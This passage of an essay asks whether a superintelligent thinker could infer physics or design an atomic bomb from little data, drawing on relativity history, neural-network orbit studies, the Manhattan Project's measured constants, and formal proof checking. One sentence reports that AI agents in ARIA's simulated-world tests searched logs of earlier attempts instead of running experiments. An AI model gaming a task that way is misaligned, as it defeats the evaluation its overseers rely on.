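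General relativity is even further out of reach, because for a falling apple its predictions differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. If the two theories predict the same pixels, a video of the apple can't change the odds between them. To tell the theories apart, astronomers used the bending of starlight and the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. titotal puts the excess at 38 seconds of arc per century, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate. The accepted figure is about 43.

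Some of titotal's critics thought a thinker might favour relativity over Newton's theory even before seeing the video, because Einstein's equations might be as simple as Newton's to a mind equally familiar with curved and flat spaces. That may be true, but the theory looked natural to Einstein largely because he already had special relativity, which he based on the behaviour of light. Comparing the length of the laws is also not enough, because a program that reproduces the video must describe the camera, the apple and the planet too, and that description is probably much longer than the laws. The shortest program overall might leave out the planet and use a cruder law, such as "everything in the picture accelerates downwards".

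### What else is in the picture

titotal had printed a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass near the start of the post, and invited readers to work out how one could derive relativity from them. Towards the end came the admission that both were computer graphics, made by programs with neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity in them. A thinker that had derived general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

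It's a good trick, but a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who specified a webcam. A real photograph contains more information. Shadows show where the light comes from, drops of water on the apple bend it, and the lens focuses different colours at slightly different places. One suggestion is to derive the laws of electromagnetism from these effects, and then relativity from those laws, without using the apple's fall at all. The camera's existence also rules out many simple worlds, just as the thinker's own existence does.

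All of this is evidence, but it's hard to infer much from it. A webcam stores three numbers for each point, one per colour filter, and the thinker doesn't know which colours those are. Many different mixtures of light produce the same three numbers. Physicists used prisms and gratings to spread light into a spectrum, and learned about atoms from the narrow dark and bright lines they found there. An ordinary webcam blurs those lines away.

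The thinker would also have trouble with units. In another LessWrong thread, people argued about whether a clever reader could decode an unlabelled image file. One thought so, because the repeating pattern would reveal the rows, and a three-dimensional scene would turn out to be the shortest description of the data. Another gave the example of readings from a machine. Anyone can see that four particular bytes change slowly, and can use this to compress the file, but they can't tell whether the bytes record a temperature or a distance, or on what scale. The apple presents the same problem. From the frames alone, the thinker gets an acceleration in pixels per frame squared. An engineer needs real sizes, but the thinker can't convert to metres and seconds unless it knows the size of something in the picture and the time between frames.

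Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he wrote only that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. titotal anticipated this reply and answered that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. What matters is whether the thinker could do anything with them. The weaker claim may well be true. As Yudkowsky points out, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it. An immortal thinker could write down general relativity before seeing the first frame, but it could also write down countless other theories, and the apple would hardly help it choose between them.

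### The facts Einstein started from

People often cite Einstein as proof that a great mind hardly needs data. The same LessWrong commenter who thought a few minutes of video would be enough pointed out that Einstein ran only thought experiments. In the most famous one, a person in a closed lift can't tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, which is the same ambiguity as in titotal's spaceship example. A thinker who noticed that a planet and a spaceship explain the apple equally well would have found Einstein's starting idea.

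But the lift works only if everything falls in the same way, and the thinker has seen one apple. Einstein had much better grounds, and he used several other results that people had spent years measuring:

- **Falling bodies.** Newton had compared pendulums of different materials and found that gravity accelerates them all equally, to about one part in a thousand. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had improved this to about one part in twenty million. (Einstein later recalled that he had been sure of the principle before he knew of Eötvös's work.)
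- **Electricity and magnetism.** Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. The current is the same whichever of them moves. The equations he used summed up decades of laboratory work by Michael Faraday and others.
- **The speed of light.** In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths, and looked for a difference due to the Earth's motion. They found none of the size they expected.
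- **The planets.** Astronomers had checked Newton's law for two centuries, so any new theory had to agree with it almost everywhere. It also had to explain Mercury.

Observations of Mercury helped Einstein reject one of his own theories. In 1913 he and Michele Besso worked out what an early version of general relativity implied for the planet, and got 18 seconds of arc per century, where the final version gave 43. Einstein didn't give up the early version at once, but in November 1915 he listed the Mercury result among his reasons for dropping it.

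More than one theory could explain the measurements. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz explained Michelson and Morley's result without relativity, by supposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasizes this gap between data and theory in *LLMs can’t jump*. Einstein once drew a diagram for a friend in which a line jumps from experience to a set of axioms, and deduction leads from the axioms to consequences that people can check. Zahavy argues that data were too scarce for Einstein to have reached general relativity by induction. 冷眸 (2026) notes in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, a commentary on the paper, that the error in Newton's theory was tiny in Einstein's day, and that astronomers blamed it on a planet nobody had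 seen.

Zahavy is probably right about the jump, but Einstein did have a little data, and it was extremely precise. Mercury's excess precession is about a hundredth of a degree per century. Yudkowsky doesn't treat Einstein as a case of pure thought either. He has argued that because there are so many possible theories, Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence just to pick out the right one.

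The same goes for Newton, who relied on Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. Kepler had given up on circles because his best model for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. The man in the cave remembers the night sky and has time to prove that an inverse-square force produces ellipses. But he is unlikely to remember where Mars was on a particular night to within a quarter of the Moon's width, so he couldn't show that the real planets move in ellipses.

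### Training a network on orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a learning machine can infer a law from observations. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The training data were ten million sequences of simulated planetary positions, each from a different solar system, at intervals of a week or six months. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

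Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law its answers followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't even depend on distance. When they gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

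A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have learned it from positions. But it didn't need to, because the researchers had also supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They got another wrong law when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In a small extra test, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the track of a planet with ten of the 450 force values filled in. The models mostly did badly at guessing the rest, but the researchers hadn't told them that the numbers were forces, and all three are now well behind the best models.

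In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and nothing told the network at the start that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu's team entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a hundred past positions, the new network behaved like Kepler, in that the shape of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity more accurately ($R^2$ about 0.998) than the force could (about 0.9). When the team gave it only the last two positions, the force could be read almost perfectly (about 0.999).

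Prior knowledge made the difference here, not the amount of data. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also knew to look for a force, and the network never produced an equation. Searching for the best predictions wouldn't have led them to the change, because the network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately.

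Still, an immortal thinker could try every length of memory and every kind of formula, and keep the most compact law that fits. With clean data on orbits, it would probably find Newton's. These experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's view that ordinary learners waste most of their evidence, but not his example of the falling apple. The simulated planets orbit at anything from about 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the change in gravity with distance is clear over that range but hardly detectable during an apple's fall.

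### Models that have read only old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test closer to Einstein's own situation. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

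Several teams have built models of this sort, but none has come close to Einstein, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from old books and newspapers, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Hla described to it Einstein's lift and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea, and mostly it failed. 张 reports that it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

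This failure is weak evidence about what a better thinker could do. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla's model had. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models by the average number of bits they need to encode each byte of a text. The better a model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. On writing from before its cutoff date, Hla's basic model needed 1.46 bits per byte, while a Llama model with eight billion parameters needed 0.86. The test texts differed, but Hla's model probably had a fairly poor grasp even of what people in its own century knew.

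Larger models trained on historical text now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. The biggest is probably Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. According to abvx's *Talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

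Talkie also shows how hard it is to seal off a thinker. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and scanning them introduces errors. 张 reports that the model's makers found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. A model that "rediscovered" relativity might have read about it in a misdated book. One way to avoid this problem is to invent worlds that nobody has written about. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, set AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, some agents searched the logs of previous attempts instead.

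Zahavy's view that language models can't make Einstein's jump, however much they read, may be too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance because the proof introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Mathematics needs no observations, so the result doesn't settle what an AI could do in physics, but it does make it risky to assume that today's failures will last.

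If a model passes Hassabis's test, it will have shown how much a thinker can deduce from the right published work. By 1911 that work included Riemann's geometry, special relativity, Eötvös's early measurements and the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, which the model could use to check its theory. It would have much less to go on if the question were about an atomic bomb, because nobody had yet discovered the neutron.

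## Facts that had to be measured: the case of the atomic bomb

The man in the cave could derive a great deal from a complete list of the laws of physics, including those nobody had found by 1911, but he would still lack facts about the particular things he wanted to use. In another forum post, titotal gives the example of a block of silicon. Electrons in silicon can't have energies within a certain range, called the band gap, and its width matters a lot to anyone making transistors. Someone who could solve the equations for pure silicon exactly still couldn't give the band gap of a particular block, because that also depends on the block's impurities, the arrangement of its atoms, and its temperature and pressure.

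titotal's other example is a password. An AI chats for a week with an employee of the company that built it, and then gets one guess at the password that keeps it off the internet. The password has at most ten characters, which by titotal's count allows about $10^{14}$ possibilities. (Ten letters and digits allow nearly $4\times10^{15}$, even without capitals.) The AI can do much better than chance, since people prefer passwords like "Visthebest1" to random strings, and an English speaker probably uses English words. But suppose it finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents adopted the cat from somebody they met once, twenty years ago, and that person had named it. A week of chat contains almost no information about how a stranger liked to name cats. With a list of popular names the AI might be right one time in a hundred, and thinking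 for longer wouldn't help much.

The laws of nature don't fix the cat's name, but they presumably determine how easily a uranium-235 nucleus splits, because every such nucleus is identical to every other. Someone who knew the laws could in principle calculate how easily it splits. (The number 235 is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus, and versions of an element with different totals are called isotopes.)

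Other facts about uranium depend on its history. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is much less useful for a bomb. Two billion years ago, uranium-235 made up more than 3%, but it decays faster than uranium-238. Even a thinker who had calculated both decay rates couldn't derive the 0.7% without knowing the uranium's age and how much of each isotope there was at the start.

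### A chain reaction without an element

The idea behind the bomb needed very little data. In 1933, a year after James Chadwick discovered the neutron, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a nucleus hit by one neutron gave off two, those two could hit two more nuclei, and so on. If each reaction causes $k$ others on average, then one reaction leads to an average of $k^n$ reactions after $n$ steps. Eighty steps turn one reaction into about 2,000 if $k=1.1$, but if $k=0.9$ the chain has almost certainly died out by then.

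Szilard could do this arithmetic in his head, but he didn't know which element, if any, had a $k$ above one. He spent several years looking for one. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent on the idea secret, that there no longer seemed much reason to maintain the patent.

That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is slightly more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, so the uranium must have split. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Fission*, the two chemists at first couldn't believe their result, and their former colleague Lise Meitner replied that it seemed impossible but that they should keep an open mind.

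Other researchers had already seen evidence of fission without recognising it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium in 1934 and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack criticised their chemistry that year and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Emilio Segrè, a member of the group, wrote in *Physics Today* (1989) that the laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew of Noddack's article and that any of them could easily have discovered fission in 1935. Noddack didn't test her suggestion either. A Swiss team reportedly saw the large electrical pulses that fission produces and blamed a faulty detector. In *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, Sime (2015) traces the delay to two false assumptions: physicists expected changes in a nucleus to be small, and chemists expected elements beyond uranium to behave like the transition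 metals.

Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* contrasts fission with the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted long before anyone detected them. But Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission within days of hearing about the barium. Their 1939 paper, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together and electric charge pushes apart. By their rough estimate, the two effects cancel at around element 100, so a small disturbance could be enough to split uranium, which is element 92. The picture of the nucleus as a drop was already in print, so a patient reader with no laboratory might well have reached this conclusion a year or two earlier. But that reader would have relied on existing measurements of nuclei, and would have learned only that uranium might split.

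### How many neutrons, and how big a target

A chain reaction also requires each fission to release enough neutrons. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so physicists could reasonably expect a few to be left over, but nobody could say how many. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) lists four figures from 1939 and 1940 for the average number released per fission: 2.2, 2.3, 3.05 and 3.5. The modern value is 2.41 for fission caused by slow neutrons.

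Small errors in this number mattered. In the autumn of 1943 Fermi lowered his estimate from 2.2 to 2.0. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans were designing the bomb, warned that the change meant the bomb would need 40% more material. It later turned out that Fermi had moved the figure in the wrong direction.

Physicists also had to know how likely a passing neutron was to split a nucleus. They express this as a *cross section*, the effective target area the nucleus presents to the neutron, measured in barns ($10^{-24}$ square centimetres). The fission cross section of uranium-235 is nearly 600 barns for slow neutrons. For the fast neutrons that matter in a bomb, it is about 1.2 barns, and this was the number people got most badly wrong.

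### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By 1940 Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, were both at the University of Birmingham. The British authorities classed them as enemy aliens but let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Peierls had published a formula for the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. Reed (2025) writes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Peierls had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. In about February 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen if someone had a large lump of pure uranium-235.

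Nobody had a lump of pure uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls (1940) had to guess its properties. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they assumed 2.3 neutrons per fission and a cross section of 10 barns, and calculated a critical mass of 600 grams. The right answer is about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times as much. Their estimate was too low mainly because the cross section they assumed was about eight times too large.

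The source of the 10 barns is uncertain. Mark Chadwick suspects it came from a Paris measurement of the *total* cross section of natural uranium, which includes neutrons that merely bounce off. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that the choice wasn't unreasonable at the time. But a 1939 paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had already included a measurement of fission itself, made by Merle Tuve's group in Washington. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but seem to have overlooked the measurement, which implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235.

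James Chadwick, who joined the committee that studied the memorandum, saw that 10 barns was far too high but suspected that 0.4 was too low. A uranium nucleus has a geometric area of about 1.7 barns, and Bohr expected the fission cross section for fast neutrons to be no larger than that. One measurement and one theoretical argument therefore suggested an answer between 0.4 and 1.7 barns, which is correct. Someone with only a library could have got that far, but Chadwick had a laboratory and started a programme to measure the cross section.

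The memorandum's conclusion was right, since an aeroplane can also carry 46 kilograms of uranium. But Frisch and Peierls would have arrived at the same 600 grams in a world where fast neutrons hardly ever split uranium-235. They acknowledged that they had no direct experiments to go on, "since nobody has ever yet built a super bomb", though they were confident of the physics. They had argued that a bomb was possible, and their argument persuaded the British government to pay for measurements. As late as November 1941, an American committee could only put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms.

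For the bomb itself, the Americans took apart four university accelerators and reassembled them at Los Alamos. Uncertainties in the important nuclear quantities were often more than 25 to 50% at the start of the project and often below 5 to 10% by 1945. The first measured cross sections were too high, probably because stray neutrons bounced off nearby objects, slowed down and caused extra fissions. For a while, this error offset neutron counts that were too low, so some early estimates of the critical mass were close to the final ones by luck.

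### The plutonium that split too often

The Americans were also planning a bomb made of plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium, and at first theorists predicted its properties very well. Around 1940, people in the United States, Britain and Germany independently saw that it should be even better for a bomb than uranium-235, some of them probably before anyone had made any. The first nuclear measurement at Los Alamos, in the summer of 1943, was on a speck of plutonium weighing 142 millionths of a gram. It gave off about 20% more neutrons per fission than uranium, in line with what the physicists had expected.

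However, heavy nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything, which is called *spontaneous fission*. The neutrons they release can start the chain reaction before a bomb is ready. Frisch and Peierls had warned of this in 1940, so the designers understood the danger, but they didn't know how often plutonium nuclei would split this way.

In the spring and summer of 1944, Segrè, now at Los Alamos, measured plutonium from a reactor. It contained more plutonium-240 than earlier samples and underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as the designers had expected. They had to abandon the planned weapon, Thin Man, and the laboratory reorganised around a much more difficult design. *Spontaneous Fission* (*Physical Review*, 1952) later reported some of the measured rates.

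### Could anyone have calculated these numbers?

By 1940, Bohr and Wheeler had correctly predicted that slow neutrons split uranium-235, while uranium-238 needs neutrons with an energy of about a million electronvolts. They also estimated that half of any sample of uranium-238 would split spontaneously in about $10^{22}$ years. To do this, they had to assume a width for the energy barrier that holds the nucleus together. Petrzhak and Flerov, the Soviet physicists who discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, point out in *Spontaneous fission of uranium* (1993) that only experiment could check that assumption. The measured figure is about $8\times10^{15}$ years, so the estimate was about a million times too long.

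Quantum mechanics makes such errors easy. A nucleus has to tunnel through the barrier, and the probability that it succeeds on a given attempt is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{2K}}$$

where $K$ depends on the height and width of the barrier and on how strongly the nucleus resists changing shape. For plutonium-240, a recent calculation gives a $K$ of about 43. If that figure is 5% too high, the predicted rate is more than seventy times too low. To predict the rate to within a factor of five, which was the size of the surprise in 1944, a theorist would need to know $K$ to within about 2%.

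That value of $K$ comes from Sánchez-Fernández, Ryssens and Goriely (2026), in *Modelling fission with microscopic input*, who say that decades of work have not produced a fully predictive theory of fission that starts from protons and neutrons. Their model gives known spontaneous fission rates to within a factor of about a thousand. In it, a nucleus can reach the splitting point through two different series of shapes. Both fit the measured spontaneous fission rates about equally well, but they lead to very different cross sections when a neutron hits plutonium. Someone who had only the spontaneous fission measurements could not tell which prediction to trust.

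Even this model depends on experiments. Marević, Schunck and Verriere (2026) write in *Narrowing the Gap Between Theory and Evaluations* that the only theory of this type that anyone can currently apply to fission has around ten adjustable numbers, which physicists have fitted to data on a chosen set of nuclei. Bender, Bernard and colleagues (2020) say in *Future of Nuclear Fission Theory* that theory in their field gives useful numbers only after such fitting, and that labels like "from first principles" may be more "wishful thinking" than reality.

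Other physicists have since got closer to first principles. *The iconic 238U* (Scalesi, Duguet and Somà, August 2026) presents the first calculation of the uranium-238 nucleus that starts from the forces between individual protons and neutrons. Those forces also contain constants fitted to experiments, but on much smaller nuclei. The calculated energy that binds the nucleus together was 3% too large, an error of 59 million electronvolts, which is roughly ten times the height of the barrier a uranium nucleus must cross to split. Much of the error should cancel when physicists compare two states of the same nucleus, but the calculation isn't yet reliable for the very stretched shapes that a nucleus passes through on its way to splitting.

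The theory is improving quickly. Marević and colleagues calculated how fast the fragments of a split nucleus spin. With these results in place of values tuned to fission data, a standard program predicted 6.08 photons per fission instead of 6.28, a difference within the usual experimental error. *A microscopic analysis of sub-barrier photo-induced fission in 236U(γ,f)* (2026) calculates how often gamma rays split uranium-236, and comes within a factor of two of the measurements over part of the range. Physicists are less sure how accurate their calculations are where there are no measurements. *Nuclear Reaction Data for Fission Products Off Stability* (Nobre, Chimanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculations are often the only source of cross sections for unstable fission products, and that nobody has quantified the effect of their simplifications.

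Nobody could have calculated the wartime numbers accurately enough in 1940, and that still seems to be true for spontaneous fission. An immortal who already had the laws and the basic constants might eventually calculate them, but he could never deduce the cat's name. For anyone with less time, the difference between these two kinds of fact hardly matters.

### Bombs designed without a final test

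The bomb's history also provides the best evidence against titotal's view that a complicated device needs trial and error. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, but they dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later without ever having detonated one, and it worked.

Large amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium began to reach Los Alamos only in late 1944, after the designers had done most of their calculations. Until then they had worked mainly from cross sections and neutron counts that the laboratory had measured on tiny samples. They measured the parts of the problem separately and calculated how the whole would behave. They could also check some of those calculations on larger pieces of metal before they used the bomb.

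Twenty years later, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how far a few young physicists could get in designing a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature. The Nth Country Experiment ran from 1964 to 1967. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined later. All three had recently finished their doctorates, and according to the Nuclear Museum they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory kept them apart from its weapons designers and made them communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

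According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists designed a plutonium bomb rather than a uranium bomb like the one used at Hiroshima, partly because the uranium bomb was too easy to be interesting. The design took them about three years of part-time work, and they considered it "credible without a test". After their final briefing, James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion.

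This is impressive, and it counts against the view that engineers always need a series of failed prototypes. But the physicists pointed out that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb could work and could read a large literature on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. They weren't completely isolated either. The rules let them use the laboratory's computers, and another document at the National Security Archive shows that support staff could carry out experiments for them, using only methods from the open literature.

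Nobody built the bomb. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, stresses how much harder it would have been to produce the materials and make the parts than to finish a design on paper. Dobson and Selden also didn't know that their design would work until Frank told them, and he could judge it because his colleagues had spent two decades testing real ones. They had not expected to get as far with a thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. They saw no way to design a credible one without testing. (In 1954 the Castle Bravo test of such a weapon had produced a far larger explosion than its designers predicted.)

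### The man in the cave and the date of his library

The man in the cave has none of these measurements. If his cave is in ordinary granite, every cubic metre of its walls contains about ten grams of uranium, but he has no way to notice it. He might imagine a substance whose smallest pieces split and make others split, and he could work out that it would explode if $k$ were above one, but he couldn't tell whether such a substance existed or which rocks might contain it. Both titotal and Colbourn said he would fail to design a bomb, and the history suggests they were right.

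If he gets a library, what he can do depends largely on its date. With the journals of 1938, he might deduce that uranium can split, as Meitner and Frisch did after they learned about the barium. With those of spring 1940, he could do better than Frisch and Peierls by finding Tuve's measurement and noticing that it looked too small. He could then argue convincingly that a bomb was possible, but he could not find out how often reactor-made plutonium splits by itself, so he might keep refining Thin Man, the plutonium gun bomb, without learning that it would fail. With the library of 1964 and enough patience, he could probably produce a working design for a fission bomb.

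## Assumptions that further thought cannot check

Somebody who designed a bomb from the library of 1964 wouldn't know whether it would work, just as Dobson and Selden didn't. A design can fail because of a faulty step in the reasoning, such as a dropped minus sign. It can also fail when every step is right but a premise is false, such as the assumption that air won't slow down a feather. With enough time, a thinker can remove nearly all the faulty steps, but false premises are much harder to remove by thinking.

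### Long chains of reasoning

If each step in an argument is right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent of one another, then $n$ steps are all right with probability $p^n$. Someone who gets 99.9% of steps right would therefore get through long arguments with probabilities of

$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.999^{10{,}000}\approx0.00005$$

This level of reliability is realistic for people. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about estimating the risk of very unlikely catastrophes, guess that a person makes about one mistake in a thousand simple calculations. They start from hospital studies, in which staff got 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong despite having every reason to be careful. On these figures, a design that took 10,000 steps would almost certainly contain a mistake. (Many slips do no harm in a design, whereas one bad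 step is enough to ruin a proof.)

Checking makes the result much more reliable, and an immortal thinker can check as often as he likes. Suppose each check catches nine mistakes out of ten. If the checks are independent, three of them reduce the error rate from one step in a thousand to one in a million, and the probability that all 10,000 steps are right rises to 0.99.

But his checks may not be independent, since someone who misremembers a formula will probably misremember it the second time too. Even very good mathematicians can't always trust their own checking. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Peter Scholze finished a long proof but wasn't certain it was correct, because it had so many parts that he might have missed something. He asked a colleague whether a computer could check it using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step, and the program confirmed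 the proof.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

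Nobody had to observe anything in the physical world to find this proof, so it is an impressive example of what deduction can do. But it did depend on earlier published work, since it draws on much of the number theory of the last fifty years.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved results) that the main theorems depend on. The check found no errors. If each declaration had been right with probability 99.9%, the chance of getting them all right would have been about $10^{-645}$. For even a 50% chance, the error rate would have to be below one in two million. So the way small error rates compound over long chains of reasoning is no obstacle to a thinker that can check its steps mechanically.

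The checking program could contain a mistake. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of nonsense that Lean appeared to accept. The lines used a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For one absurd request, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled version gave the whole text. Lean could then prove that an empty string was equal to one with words in it, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The fault lay outside the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler.

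The Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

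The communities also had to confirm that the statement in the code means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They relied on number theorists who had read it carefully. A program can verify that a formal statement follows from others, but not that it expresses the intended idea.

Statements about the physical world raise a similar difficulty. Somebody could give Lean the physics Frisch and Peierls used as axioms, including their assumption that the fission cross section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons is 10 barns. Lean would then accept a proof that 600 grams of the metal can sustain a chain reaction. The assumption would appear in the list of axioms, which is useful, but nothing in Lean would show that the true figure is about 1.2 barns.

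Suppose a machine depends on a hundred such premises, each 99% likely to be true and all independent. The chance that they are all true is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, the same as for the thousand unchecked steps. Checking would have raised the chance for the steps almost to 1, but the chance for the premises stays at 0.37 until somebody gets more evidence about them.

### The chance that an argument is sound

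Ord and colleagues give a formula for how far to trust a calculation that might rest on a mistake. Let $X$ be the event in question and $A$ the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

A report that calculates the probability of $X$ gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of $X$ if the report is right. Finding $P(X)$ also requires $P(A)$, the probability that the report is right, and $P(X\mid \neg A)$, the probability of $X$ if it is wrong. Both have to come from outside the report.

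Suppose the man in the cave gets a library and designs a machine, and his calculations give it a 99.9% chance of working. He thinks there is a 70% chance that his theory and assumptions are good enough, and a 5% chance that the machine would work anyway if they aren't. The probability that it works is then

$$0.999\times0.7+0.05\times0.3\approx0.714$$

If he spends another thousand years on the calculations and raises the 99.9% to 99.9999%, the answer becomes 0.715. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the argument is sound, and the extra calculations don't reduce it.

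The paper applies the formula to catastrophes. If a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. The correction matters most for claims of near certainty, and a first-try design with thousands of parts requires near certainty about most of them.

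According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its underlying theory is inadequate, because the model that applies the theory to the case leaves out something important, or because somebody made a mistake in the calculation. An immortal can make calculation mistakes very rare and can add a second argument in case the first one fails. But no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would require another argument about the first, which might be flawed too.

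### Castle Bravo

The paper's main example of an inadequate model is Castle Bravo, the thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and an actual yield of 15. In the usual explanation, the designers made a false assumption about the two lithium isotopes in the bomb's fuel. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, and this supposedly provided the extra energy.

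The lithium-7 explanation is wrong, though it would otherwise be a perfect example of a false premise. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, write that modern calculations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with different programs and got similar results. Some other part of the original calculation must have been at fault, perhaps the equations for how the materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. Few documents from the time explain the discrepancy, and Bates and Chadwick think the real reason may never be fully understood.

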